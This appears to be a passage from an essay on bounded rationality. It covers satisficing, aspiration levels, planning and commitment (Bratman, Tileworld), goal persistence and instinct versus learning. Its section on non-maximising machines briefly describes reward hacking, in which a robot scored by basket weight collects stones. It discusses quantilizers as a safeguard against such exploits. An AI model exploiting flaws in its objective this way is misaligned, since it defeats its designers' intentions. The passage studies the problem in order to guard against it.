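The next year, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little an organism could know and still survive. His organism lives in a maze of branching paths with food at a few of the branch points. It can see a short way ahead and store enough energy to go without food for a while. It wanders until it sees food, goes straight to it, eats, and rests until it is hungry again.

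Four numbers determine whether it survives from one meal to the next:

- *p* is the proportion of branch points that have food.
- *d* is the number of paths leading on from each branch point.
- *v* is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- *H* is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings *d*ᵛ new branch points into view. The organism must see food within *H* − *v* moves, because it then needs up to *v* moves to get there. The chance that it fails is the chance that every point it sees in that time is empty, so

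probability of survival = 1 − (1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*d*ᵛ).

Simon assumed that food lies at one point in 10,000, that ten paths lead from each point, and that the organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to find food before it starves. The organism then sees 1,000 new points per move and has nearly a 10% chance of seeing food on each move. The formula gives it about a 1 in 22,000 chance of starving before its next meal. A blind organism, which could find food only by landing on it, would have only about a 1% chance of surviving.

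Better eyesight helps far more than a bigger stomach. If the organism could search for 133 moves instead of 100, its chance of starving would fall to about 1 in 600,000. If it could see four moves ahead instead of three, it would fall to about 1 in 10⁴³. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and direct movement matter where resources are rare. The environment matters just as much. If food were ten times rarer, the original organism would starve more than a third of the time.

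Suppose the organism also needs water. Simon's organism never has to work out how much food it would give up for a given amount of water, as an economist might ask, because each need has its own store and its own level. When a store is low, the organism looks for whatever refills it, and once the store is full, more of the same thing has no value. If both stores are low, a simple rule is to attend first to the one that will run out sooner. An organism with food for twelve moves and water for thirty looks for food, though it can stop to drink if it passes water on the way.

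This works because the organism has time to spare. It can go 103 moves without eating, but it takes between ten and eleven moves on average to see food and up to three more to reach it. It can use the remaining time to meet other needs or to rest. Simon concluded that such an organism needs no utility function and no procedure for calculating rates of exchange between its wants.

The organism compares its needs on a common scale, the time until each store runs out. It can measure that time, but it would have to invent a relative value for food and water. The method is of little use for goals that never become urgent. A robot would not break down without a map of the orchard, so a rule based on what will run out first would always put the map last. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* uses the organism to suggest that people might search harder when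 they face losses because, like the organism, they have to explore when they are below a threshold and can rest once they are above it.

### Goals that cannot be compared

Simon's 1955 paper had already extended the aspiration level to several goals at once. A person comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept the first job that meets them all. Engineers do something similar when they build a program that sorts images or messages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may maximise its accuracy while requiring only that its speed and rate of false alarms be acceptable.

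Minimum levels for several goals may be impossible to meet together, or so easy that dozens of options meet them. The economist Reinhard Selten (1998) addressed this in his aspiration adaptation theory, in which the decision-maker adjusts the levels one step at a time. It ranks the goals by urgency and also has one goal whose level it would lower first. If it can achieve the current combination of levels, it tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal, then the next most urgent if that fails. If it cannot achieve the combination, it lowers the level of the goal chosen for that purpose. It stops when it can achieve the combination but cannot raise any of the levels.

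Suppose the orchard robot uses one unit of charge for each apple and two for each row it maps, and has 14 units. It starts with a target of eight apples and two mapped rows, which would use 12 units. If mapping is more urgent, it raises the target to three rows and stops, since any further step would take more than 14. If apples are more urgent and rise in steps of two, it ends with ten apples and two rows. It never has to decide how many apples a row is worth. If a colder day cuts the charge to 10 units, a robot aiming for eight apples and three rows could lower its apple target to six and then to four, at which point the plan would need only the 10 units available.

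At both stopping points in the first example, the robot cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other, so both are sensible in that respect. Many other combinations share this property, and which one the robot reaches depends on its starting point, step size and order of urgency, all of which Selten's theory takes as given. The order of urgency brings back a rate of exchange, as a critic could point out, but only locally, because the robot has to judge which goal matters more at its current position, not how it would trade the goals off everywhere else.

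### A life of many goals

The philosopher David Schmidtz applied satisficing to a whole life in *Rational Choice and Moral Agency* (1995). Time spent on one goal is unavailable for the others. Someone who insists on finding the best possible job may spend time searching that she could have spent working, seeing friends or learning the cello. Schmidtz argues that she does better to decide what kind of job would be good enough, stop looking when she finds one, and turn to her other goals. Aiming for less than the best on each goal can serve the whole set of goals better.

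Diminishing returns make his case stronger. Suppose a person has 100 evenings and five pursuits, and each evening spent on a pursuit closes a tenth of the remaining gap between her level and perfection. If she spends twenty evenings on each, she gets 88% of the way in all five. If she spends sixty on one and ten on each of the others, she gets more than 99% of the way in the first and 65% in the rest. Moving forty evenings to one pursuit gains her 12 percentage points there and loses her 23 in each of the other four.

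Schmidtz defends settling for less only when a person has a reason to turn down the better option, such as another goal that it would harm. He disagrees with another philosopher, Michael Slote, who had argued that turning down a better option can be rational even when taking it would require no sacrifice.

Michael Byron objected in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998) that satisficing defended in this way is no alternative to maximising. If the job-hunter stops because stopping is better for her life as a whole, she is aiming for the best life overall, and satisficing is one of her means to it. If stopping is not better, it is hard to see why it would be rational.

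Schmidtz can accept most of this, since his claim is about strategy. But Byron's reply assumes that there is a best life overall. If a person's goals have no common scale, there may be many lives that she could not improve in one way without making them worse in another, and no way to rank them. She would then need aspiration levels for her life as well as for the job. Byron would still be right that she has no reason to refuse a better job if taking it sacrifices nothing else she cares about, and Selten's procedure would also continue while such an improvement was available.

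### Machines that do not maximise

Some researchers in AI safety give a different reason for stopping short of the maximum. A designer's utility function may contain mistakes, and the highest-scoring action often exploits one. If the orchard robot's builders score it by the weight of its basket, it may score highest by collecting stones.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a machine that limits this danger. The designer first chooses a base distribution, such as the plans a competent gardener might make, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. The machine ranks these plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* by probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 1%, it picks a plan that the gardener might have made in the best 1% of her attempts, as judged by the utility function.

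No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which yields a bound on harm:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution.

The bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one the designer has not thought of. If one in 100,000 of the gardener's plans would ruin a tree, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% will choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 times, even if its utility function gives that plan the highest score. The information-theoretic agent of Ortega and colleagues also starts from a default, but has no such bound. The higher a plan's utility, the more the agent favours it, so a large enough overestimate of a rare, harmful plan's utility could make the agent almost certain to choose it.

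How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. If ordinary gardeners often ruin trees, a limit of a hundred times as often is not reassuring, and the same is true of a rare harm that is bad enough. The bound also weakens quickly when the machine makes many separate choices. If it makes twenty in a row with *q* = 10% each time, some sequences of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The machine can avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans. Quantilizing also doesn't guarantee good performance. If one plan in a million is brilliant, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% will choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

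In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have the designer specify a range of acceptable average results, which can cover several criteria at once. The machine then chooses actions so that its expected total falls in that range.

Suppose the robot's target is an average of ten apples. Staying near the dock can yield from three to eight apples on average, depending on what the robot does afterwards, and going beyond the hedge can yield from six to eighteen. The robot could go beyond the hedge and aim for ten there. It could also toss a coin and aim for eight near the dock on heads or twelve beyond the hedge on tails, which also averages ten. At each later step, it sets new targets that average out to its previous target. Because there are usually many ways to do this, the designer can add other requirements, such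 as avoiding drastic changes to the orchard.

If the target is attainable and the machine's model of its environment is correct, its expected total will be in the range, though its actual total may not be. A plan with an even chance of picking no apples or twenty also averages ten, and so might a plan that wrecks the hedge. Much of the safety therefore has to come from the added requirements, which need as much care as a utility function would.

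The method doesn't save much computation either. The machine has to determine which targets it can reach from each situation. To do this, it must calculate the highest and lowest totals available there, which means solving both the maximiser's problem and the corresponding minimisation problem. For a planner facing the orchard's four trillion situations, aiming for exactly ten apples on average is no easier than aiming for as many as possible.

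## Why limited reasoners set goals and stick to them

A planner that can't work through four trillion situations can shrink its problem by deciding part of the plan in advance. If the orchard robot decides in the morning to map three rows and be on the dock by dusk, it only has to find a way to do those two things, rather than the best use of the whole day, and it can ignore most of what it passes.

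Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, allow that a reasoner without limits could perhaps work out at every instant which course of action has the highest expected utility. Such a reasoner would seem not to need goals, as Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*. But a limited reasoner can't choose each act afresh, the argument continues, so it needs standing goals and plans to narrow what it considers. Goals and plans can do this only if the reasoner usually doesn't reconsider them.

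The argument about unlimited reasoners holds for subgoals and plans but not for final goals. An agent that could calculate everything would still need some ranking of outcomes to start from. It wouldn't need a plan for reaching the dock, because it could recalculate its next step after every move. Missing information wouldn't change this, since the agent could recalculate whenever it learned something.

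A plan can be useful even to an agent that doesn't need it for its own thinking, because other people may rely on it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, describe a cook who decides in the morning to make lasagne and can then ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. A cook with unlimited reasoning ability could recalculate all day and still make lasagne, by counting the housemate's wasted trip as a reason not to change the menu. But the housemate can't follow those calculations and may find it easier to rely on a cook who sticks to plans.

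Real agents can't choose each act afresh, given how many plans even the orchard robot has. It doesn't follow that they need goals, because there are other ways to avoid thinking. Simon's organism manages with a store for each need and a simple rule for refilling it. Some engineers do the reasoning in advance and build the results into a machine as fixed responses, which works if they can foresee the situations it will meet. But a robot whose program for getting home is "left at the third tree, then straight on" is stuck when a branch blocks the path, while a robot that has the dock as its goal can look for another way round. The argument therefore shows that goals are useful to a limited reasoner that meets situations for which it has no good stored response, not that every limited reasoner needs them.

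### What a subgoal saves

Suppose the robot is twelve steps from a tree beyond the hedge and has three options at each step. There are 3¹², or 531,441, paths to check. If it first picks the gap in the hedge as a halfway point, it can search for a six-step path to the gap and then another from the gap to the tree. Each search covers 3⁶, or 729, paths, for a total of 1,458, which is about 1/364 of the original number. Three evenly spaced subgoals would leave only 4 × 3³ = 108 paths. A subgoal near the start saves much less. With one after two steps, the robot would still have 3² + 3¹⁰ = 59,058 paths to check.

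These figures are for a planner that checks every path. A planner that stores the best continuation from each place does less work to begin with, so a subgoal saves it less. Finding a subgoal also takes work. If the robot had to search both halves for every candidate, trying 364 candidates would take almost as much work as the full search.

A reasoner that commits to a subgoal will miss the best path if that path doesn't go through the subgoal. If a robot can only get past a hedge through one gap, it loses nothing by aiming for the gap first. If it chooses a dock as its halfway point and the best route doesn't pass the dock, it will miss that route however carefully it searches each half. A subgoal in the right place can still fail if it leaves out something that matters later. The shortest way to the gap might climb a steep bank and drain the battery, leaving the robot unable to finish the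 trip. "Reach the gap with at least seven units of charge" would be a better subgoal.

A subgoal may be worth having even if it rules out the best path. According to Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Correa and colleagues proposed that the best sequence of subgoals minimises the total resources used for acting and planning. Suppose the best route uses 12 units of charge, the best route past a certain landmark uses 14, and checking 100,000 paths uses 1. A full search finds the best route but uses about 5.3 units on planning, for a total of about 17.3. Aiming for the landmark first uses only about 0.01 units on planning, for a total of about 14.01.

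Singhi and colleagues tested how much a good subgoal helps a planner that looks only one round ahead. Their simulated planner has twenty rounds to bring five quantities on an imaginary farm near zero and keep them there. One of the quantities, crowding, compounds, so a value of 10 would grow to nearly 600 in ten rounds if nothing else affected it. A computer search for the most helpful subgoal returned reducing crowding to zero and the number of "space worms" to four. This subgoal raised the planner's average score from 0.07 to 0.70. The researchers report that it also improved the performance of people who did the task online.

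In this case the subgoal made up for short-sightedness rather than saving search, since a planner that looks one round ahead does little searching. The computer tried about 100,000 candidates to find that subgoal, so the experiment shows that people benefit from a good subgoal they are given, but not how well they find their own.

An earlier experiment with a similar farm suggests that people plan much less well than a planner without limits would. Prystawski and colleagues gave 111 people ten rounds to reach a target, and scored them on their final distance from it and the inputs they used, so lower scores were better. The median score was 116, compared with 4.7 for an optimal planner. People typically changed two inputs at a time, while the optimal planner changed four. Models with limited attention, limited foresight or both best explained the behavior of an estimated 97% of people, while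 the optimal model best explained that of fewer than 1%.

One model, with limited attention, simplifies the farm and then plans several rounds ahead. Another includes every connection but plans only one round ahead. People whose choices fitted the first model scored better than those whose choices fitted the second (112 against 162), which is some evidence for narrowing what one considers. But contrary to one prediction, people did no better in situations that were easy for the limited models.

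### When goals share means

Dividing a problem into parts works best when the parts are mostly independent. A person with six errands might have three possible trips. Two of the trips cover three different errands each, so together they cover all six. The third covers four errands, two from each of the other trips. Someone who starts with the trip that covers the most errands will need all three trips, when two would have been enough.

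In *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023) studied larger versions of this problem. They gave people a network of 24 activities and 24 goals in which each activity achieved four goals, and asked them to achieve every goal with as few activities as possible. No known method solves all such problems quickly, but some networks are much easier than others. The researchers measured a network's difficulty by its "treewidth", which is 1 for a connected network without loops and grows as the connections become more tangled. One algorithm's running time doubles each time the treewidth increases by 1, so it takes about 500 times as long for a treewidth of 14 as for a treewidth of 5.

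People had more trouble with the tangled networks too. More than 90% found a best solution when the treewidth was 5, but only about 30% did when it was 14, even though the networks had the same number of activities, goals and connections. Performance also fell as treewidth rose in two more experiments. In the second experiment, people could choose only five activities and had to achieve as many goals as possible. The third used New Year's resolutions as the goals and lists instead of drawings. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results, because people in the first two experiments rated their motivation at about 8 out of 9 whatever the network.

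Treewidth is only part of the explanation. In the second experiment, the number of ways to build up a best solution step by step predicted success better than treewidth did. In ordinary life, people also have to remember their goals and discover the connections between them, so the experiments probably understate the difficulty. A reasoner can make things easier by having fewer goals, or goals that depend less on one another.

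### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman based his theory of intention on the idea that plans save thinking. In his view, intending to do something involves a commitment to doing it that merely desiring it may not. Someone who intends to read a book today stops considering whether to read it and works out how to get it. She rules out options that would prevent her from reading it and makes her other plans assuming she will.

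Plans can play this part only if they are consistent, stable and partial. Plans are consistent if the agent could carry them all out together if her beliefs were true. A plan to spend all her cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan to buy the book somehow. Plans should be stable because an agent who keeps reconsidering them saves no effort. They should be partial because changing circumstances often make details settled far in advance useless. The agent can decide to buy the book and leave the route and the choice of credit card for later, as long as she fills in each step by the time she needs it.

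Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a design for a planning machine, known as IRMA. It belongs to a family of "belief-desire-intention" architectures, so called because the machine represents all three. According to the philosopher John Pollock's *Planning Agents*, the first of the family that anyone implemented was a system called PRS, in 1987. IRMA works as follows:

1. A means-end reasoner looks at each partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in.
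2. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when something in the environment changes.
3. A compatibility filter compares every option with the existing plans and passes on those that fit.
4. An override mechanism works alongside the filter and lets through a clashing option if it meets one of a set of conditions.
5. A deliberation process weighs the options that remain and adds its choice to the machine's plans.

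The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. It might check only whether a new option overlaps in time with something already in the plan. A filter this crude will let through some options that conflict with the plan and block some that don't.

Even with a filter, the robot has to compare some plans. Pollock argues in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* that a realistic agent can't aim for the best plan, and that expected values alone don't settle these comparisons, partly because plans differ in scope. A plan for the robot's whole day may be worth more than a plan for its morning simply because it covers more time, yet the morning plan may leave room for a better afternoon than the full-day plan provides.

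### When to reconsider

The override conditions determine how readily an agent reconsiders its plans. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it stops to reconsider a plan because another option conflicts with it, and bold when it carries on with the plan. Their example is Rosie, a robot that goes to fix a computer display and brings a replacement picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Result |
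|---|---|---|
| The contrast is at zero | Reconsiders and turns it up | Saves an expensive tube |
| Repairing the old tube would be slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Gains less than the thinking cost |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Wastes the thinking |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than its own | Carries on | Saves the thinking |
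| A slightly better spare, easy to assess | Carries on | Misses a gain |
| A slightly better spare, slow to assess | Carries on | Saves more than it loses |

A designer can't get every case right. If Rosie reconsiders whenever there might be a way to save a tube, it will sometimes waste time on old tubes that aren't worth repairing. If Rosie is harder to interrupt, it will sometimes replace a tube when it only had to turn up the contrast. Bratman and colleagues suggest that Rosie could adjust the conditions for reconsidering itself, making them stricter after too much fruitless thinking and looser after too many missed opportunities. Simon's reasoner adjusts its aspiration level in a similar way.

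Researchers have compared such policies in Tileworld, a simulation from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot carries tiles across a grid to fill holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses, so a hole may vanish while the robot is planning how to reach it.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which complete their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity, in a simplified Tileworld. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information it had and how likely its actions were to work.

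Pollack writes in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that their results supported filtering in general. Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version of the simulation. The original robot had little to deliberate about, because filling a given hole always earned the same score. Pollack's robot also had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more if a tile matched the shape of the hole. The experiment included 51 trials of each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change.

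The most committed agents scored higher on average than the least committed ones at every rate of change. The difference was small when the world changed slowly, grew as the rate increased, and then shrank again. It was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Beyond a certain point, more commitment did not raise scores further.

Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world few new options appear and there is plenty of time to consider them, so filtering helps little. As the world speeds up, there are more options to filter out and less time to think. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity hurts it more. At the fastest rate, both kinds of agent failed at nearly everything.

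These results depend on how long thinking takes compared with acting. If thinking took no time, a cautious agent would lose nothing by reconsidering and could take every opportunity that a bold agent missed. Pollack helped design both the architecture and the test, but Kinny and Georgeff's separate experiments make it less likely that the benefit of filtering came from her particular set-up.

A reasoner can also end up with too few resources to finish a goal it has started. *Case-based explanations and goal specific resource estimations* (Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues, 2020) describes GATAR, a program that controls a simulated underwater vehicle clearing mines from shipping lanes. When the vehicle finds mines in an unexpected place, the program looks up a possible explanation, such as an enemy ship, and forms goals in response, such as clearing the mines, catching the ship or rerouting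 the freight ships. It discards goals that need more resources than it has and chooses the one with the highest priority, breaking ties in favor of the goal that needs the fewest resources. It keeps checking, and switches if it no longer has enough resources for its current goal or if another goal of at least equal priority comes to need fewer resources than the current one.

The researchers compared GATAR with a program that chose among the new goals at random and one that ignored them. They measured how many freight ships got through safely. When the ships set off at the same time as the vehicle, all three programs did equally badly. When the vehicle had a head start, GATAR did best. The random program did worse with the longest head start than with a shorter one, because it spent time on less valuable goals such as chasing the enemy.

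The comparison covered only ten scenarios, and the researchers wrote the rules for priorities and costs by hand. Neither of the other systems chose its goals sensibly and then stuck to them, so the experiment can't show how much GATAR gained from monitoring and switching.

### Why people cling to goals

In laboratory tasks, people usually persist with a goal for longer than would maximise their reward. Holton and colleagues point out that sunk costs can't fully explain this, although economists often say that people carry on because of what they have already invested. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs of each either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to keep their goal, though they had not yet invested anything in it.

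In an earlier study by Holton and colleagues, people worked towards a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives kept changing. As they made progress, they paid less attention to the alternatives. A fall in the value of their own goal was more likely to make them give it up than an equal rise in the value of another. The most committed people were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

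This pattern suggests a way to monitor a goal with little effort. A person can compare progress with a stored standard, such as the usual rate of progress, and consider alternatives only when progress falls short. This works much like an override that responds to problems with the current plan and ignores most evidence in favor of other plans. A person who uses this method will miss some better goals but won't stay stuck with a failing one.

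Holton and colleagues give three reasons why stubbornness might be useful. The first is that it requires less thought. A cook who has chosen lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other dish and avoids the effort of switching between recipes. People who are stubborn about a goal are often flexible about how to reach it. If the usual shop has run out of pasta sheets, the cook may drive to another without reconsidering the menu.

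Goals can also protect a decision from temptation, and this reason for sticking to them has little to do with the effort of thinking. In the morning, the cook would rather have a home-made dinner than an overpriced takeaway, but the preference may reverse for a few minutes outside the takeaway shop. A person with unlimited computing power and the same shifting preferences would have the same problem, because calculating faster doesn't settle which preference to act on.

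Finally, a goal can supply motivation that its original purpose does not. Holton and colleagues borrow the example of playing a sport from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up football for exercise or company, but during the match they try to win. They would find it hard to decide where to kick the ball by asking what is best for their health. Winning begins as a means but works like a final goal until the match ends, and some players keep pursuing it when it no longer brings them exercise or company.

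It is still uncertain whether these benefits explain human persistence. As Ortega and colleagues warned, someone can construct an objective to fit any behaviour, and can always claim that persistence that loses money in a laboratory has some benefit elsewhere. But the account does predict that people will be more stubborn when information is hard to get, when they expect temptation, and when a goal serves an abstract value instead of a basic need such as hunger. Holton and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish whether people adjust their commitment in this way.

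### Keeping a plan when the reasons change

An obvious objection to sticking with a plan is that an agent should act on reasons. If the reasons for the plan no longer hold, or a better option has appeared, it seems irrational to continue merely because the plan exists.

The usual reply is to distinguish a good policy for reconsidering plans from a good decision on a single occasion. Suppose the orchard robot comes across 100 options in a season that clash with its plans, and weighing each one uses charge worth 0.3 apples. Ten of the options would gain it 2 apples each, and the rest would gain it nothing. If it weighs them all, it gains 20 apples but uses charge worth 30. If it ignores them all, it breaks even. It does better if it reconsiders only when it sees a large patch of red, assuming that checking for red uses almost no charge. If it sees red for eight of the good options and twelve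 of the others, it gains 16 apples and uses charge worth 6.

With this policy the robot ignores two options worth weighing, and each time an observer could correctly say that it should have stopped. But the robot can't identify those two without weighing options it now ignores. If it used a more sensitive cue that caught all ten good options along with fifty of the others, it would gain 20 apples and spend 18. Bratman and colleagues add that a machine which deliberated only when it was going to change its plan for the better wouldn't need to deliberate, because it could switch plans whenever the cue appeared.

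This reply justifies not considering alternatives, but it gives an agent less reason to keep its plan once it has considered them. By the time the robot finds that an option is better by 2 apples, it has already used the charge, so keeping the old plan would save nothing. Ignoring such conclusions would be a bad policy unless switching has drawbacks of its own or the agent has reason to distrust its present judgement, as the cook does outside the takeaway.

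Bratman came to judge the reconsideration of plans differently for people and machines. He conjectured that the designer of a planning machine might judge its habits of reconsideration by their results, and then count an act as rational if it comes from good habits. For people, who can reflect on their own plans, he defended a more restricted version of this view. The difference makes sense, because a designer has to set the machine's habits in advance, while a person who notices that a plan has lost its point can drop it immediately.

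## Instinct and other guidance a reasoner starts with

A designer could set all of a machine's behaviour in advance, not just its habits, leaving it nothing to work out. Immanuel Kant asked why nature had not done this with people. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that if nature's only purpose for people were survival and happiness, reason would be a poor means to it. Instinct would have guided their actions more exactly and secured their happiness more reliably. He added that people who devote a cultivated reason to enjoying life often end up less content, and that some of them envy those who live closer to instinct.

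Kant concluded that reason must have another purpose, to produce a will that is good in itself. He assumed that nature gives a creature only the organs best suited to their purposes, which natural selection does not guarantee. His claim that instinct is more exact than reasoning also holds only in circumstances that the fixed behaviour fits.

A year later, in *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, Kant retold the story of Genesis as a guess about how reason first appeared. At first, instinct guided people to food through smell and taste. Then they began to compare, and tried a fruit because it looked like a familiar one or because another animal ate it. Even if the fruit harmed them, they discovered that they could choose a way of life, while other animals had only one. Kant thought that anxiety soon followed. Instinct had limited them to wanting a few things, and now they could want endlessly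 many, with no obvious way to choose among them and no way to return to living by instinct. He also thought that reason, helped by imagination, could create desires that no natural drive supported.

### Too few instincts or too many

In his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772), Johann Gottfried Herder argued that the narrower an animal's way of life, the stronger and surer its instincts. A bee, for example, builds its comb perfectly but does little else. He thought that humans have weak instincts because their way of life is not so narrow, and that they rely on reflection instead. The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen developed this into a theory of human nature in *Man* (1940). He called the human being a "deficient being", poor in instincts and open to far more impressions than it can use. In his view, people manage because habits and institutions relieve them of most decisions. Institutions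 in his theory play much the same role for a society as plans play for an individual in Bratman's.

William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that humans have more instincts than any other animal, including fear, curiosity, sociability, jealousy and play. He thought humans seem to have few because their instincts block one another. A strange object can arouse both curiosity and fear, and a small difference in the situation determines which one the person acts on. According to James, reason alone can't suppress an impulse, but it can bring to mind something that arouses a contrary impulse.

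On Gehlen's view, a person who doesn't know what to pursue lacks guidance, while on James's view the person has too much guidance, and it conflicts. Either could explain the same person's hesitation, so we can't tell from hesitation alone which view is right. The answer also depends on what counts as an instinct.

### What an instinct is

An instinct is a behaviour or drive that is largely set before individual experience and triggered by cues. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026), a preprint on how instinct and learning evolve, gives the example of a greylag goose retrieving an egg that has rolled away. Once the goose has started, it completes the movement even if someone removes the egg.

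Hunger is another kind of instinct, one that makes an animal look for food without determining where it looks. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, traces both kinds to a theory that the American psychologist Wallace Craig published in 1918. In Craig's account, an animal first becomes restless and stays so until it gets a certain stimulus or gets away from one. Meanwhile, it behaves flexibly and can learn better ways to reach the stimulus. The stimulus then sets off a rigid chain of movements, after which the animal rests. Later researchers each kept a different half of the theory. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, treated drives as the force behind learning. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animals in more natural surroundings, called only the rigid chain an instinct.

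Craig's distinction removes much of the conflict between Gehlen and James. People have few rigid chains as long as the one a spider follows to build a web, but they have many drives. Gehlen was mostly thinking of the chains, and James counted both. James's list is still open to the complaint that naming an instinct explains nothing. Saying that people collect things because they have a collecting instinct only describes what they do.

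The psychologist Daniel Lehrman made a stronger version of this complaint in 1953. According to Dhein, Lehrman thought that calling a behaviour instinctive discourages researchers from asking how it develops. It also suggests that some behaviour develops without any contribution from the environment, which is very unlikely. Lehrman also objected that the word combines several properties. A researcher may find that a whole species shares a behaviour and infer that it evolved for a purpose, or that it would develop in almost any environment. But a behaviour can have one of these properties without the others. People everywhere blow on hot food, for example, but they might all have learned to by burning their tongues.

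Dhein replies that the point about development matters only to someone who studies development. A researcher who wants to know which nerve cells make an adult toad shoot out its tongue doesn't need to settle how the toad came to have them. Finding one property in the bundle can be a reason to test for the others, though it doesn't prove they are present.

Dhein's main example is a 2018 study of desert ants by Wolf and colleagues. An ant can measure how far it has walked by something like counting its steps, and by how fast the ground moves across its field of view. When the researchers made the two measures disagree, the ants often walked home a distance between the two. To explain this, the researchers borrowed Lorenz's picture of an instinct as a tank that fills and then empties. In their model, each measure has its own tank, which fills on the way out and drains on the way back, and an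 ant starts searching for its nest when one of its tanks is empty. This shows that biologists still find the old concept useful, but not that they would have missed these hypotheses without it.

To save the concept of instinct, Dhein gives up the claim that instincts develop in a special way. That claim matters little for a reasoner deciding what to pursue, because a drive the reasoner did not choose will influence its decision whether the drive came from genes, conditions in the egg or early experience. The origin does matter for explaining why members of a species inherit some abilities and learn others.

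### Inheriting a behaviour or learning it

A caddisfly larva, whose nervous system weighs a fraction of a milligram, builds an underwater shelter by sorting grains of sand and bits of plant by size and weight and binding them with silk. An inherited routine like this needs no practice and only a small brain, but it may fail if conditions change. Learning can adjust to new conditions, but it takes time and energy and involves mistakes. The usual view is therefore that stable environments favour instinct and changeable ones favour learning, and that animals with more of one have less of the other.

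Learning can also help an instinct to evolve, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Suppose some animals learn to crack a nutritious nut with a stone. If the nuts remain important for many generations, selection will favour animals that learn the trick faster, perhaps because they like handling stones. Eventually their descendants may need hardly any learning. Selection would have been unlikely to produce the whole trick at once in animals that could not learn.

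*Not so Basic Instinct*, which has not been through peer review, models this for a task with several steps, all of which must succeed. An animal's fitness is

W = 1 + B*q*^(*N* − *m*) − (*N* − *m*)*l* − M − *gm*.

- *N* is the number of steps, and *m* is the number that are innate.
- B is the benefit of completing the task.
- *q* is the chance of successfully learning any one step.
- *l* is the cost of trying to learn a step.
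- M is the cost of maintaining a brain that can learn this well.
- *g* is the genetic cost of making a step innate.

Suppose the task has five steps, with B = 10, *q* = 0.8, *l* = 0.2 and *g* = 1.5. The fitness values below leave out M, which is the same in every column.

| Innate steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 3.28 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3.50 |

An animal that inherits the whole routine does best. But a species that learns every step can't evolve the inherited routine by making one step innate at a time, because each of the first three changes lowers fitness. A species that already has three innate steps will go on to evolve five. Two species with the same task and the same trade-offs can therefore end up with opposite solutions, depending on where they started.

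The preprint also concludes that the best level of learning ability falls as more steps become innate, but this does not hold in general. The argument assumes that *q*^(*N* − *m* − 1) shrinks as *m* grows, when it actually grows because *q* is less than 1. Going from five learned steps to four reduces the benefit of slightly better learning only if *q* is above 0.8.

More surprisingly, according to the preprint, animals with brains beyond a certain size could have both more instincts and more ability to learn. In its second model, each unit of behaviour is innate or learned, whichever benefits the animal more. Small brains learn badly, so instinct works better. In medium-sized brains, learning has improved enough to replace instinct. In large brains, learning may have almost stopped improving while innate units keep getting easier to encode and combine, so instinct becomes the better option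 again. A large brain also has room for more units.

This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the benefits of innate units keep growing after those of learning level off. Because every unit in the model has the same payoffs, either all units are innate or none are at any given brain size. In a large brain all of them are innate, so it has nothing left to learn even though it could learn well.

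A further version of the model produces a mixture of instinct and learning by separating basic abilities from the links between them. An innate grasp that adds 0.3 to fitness in one task doesn't outweigh a genetic penalty of 1, but it does if it adds that much in each of five tasks, for a total of 1.5. The order in which to grasp, lift and turn usually serves only one task, so it is more likely to remain learned. This seems the more plausible way for a large-brained animal to have plenty of both instinct and learning, though it still needs testing against real species.

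### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Evolution can also build in a way of judging results and leave the behaviour to learning. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward and the machine learns which actions bring more of it.

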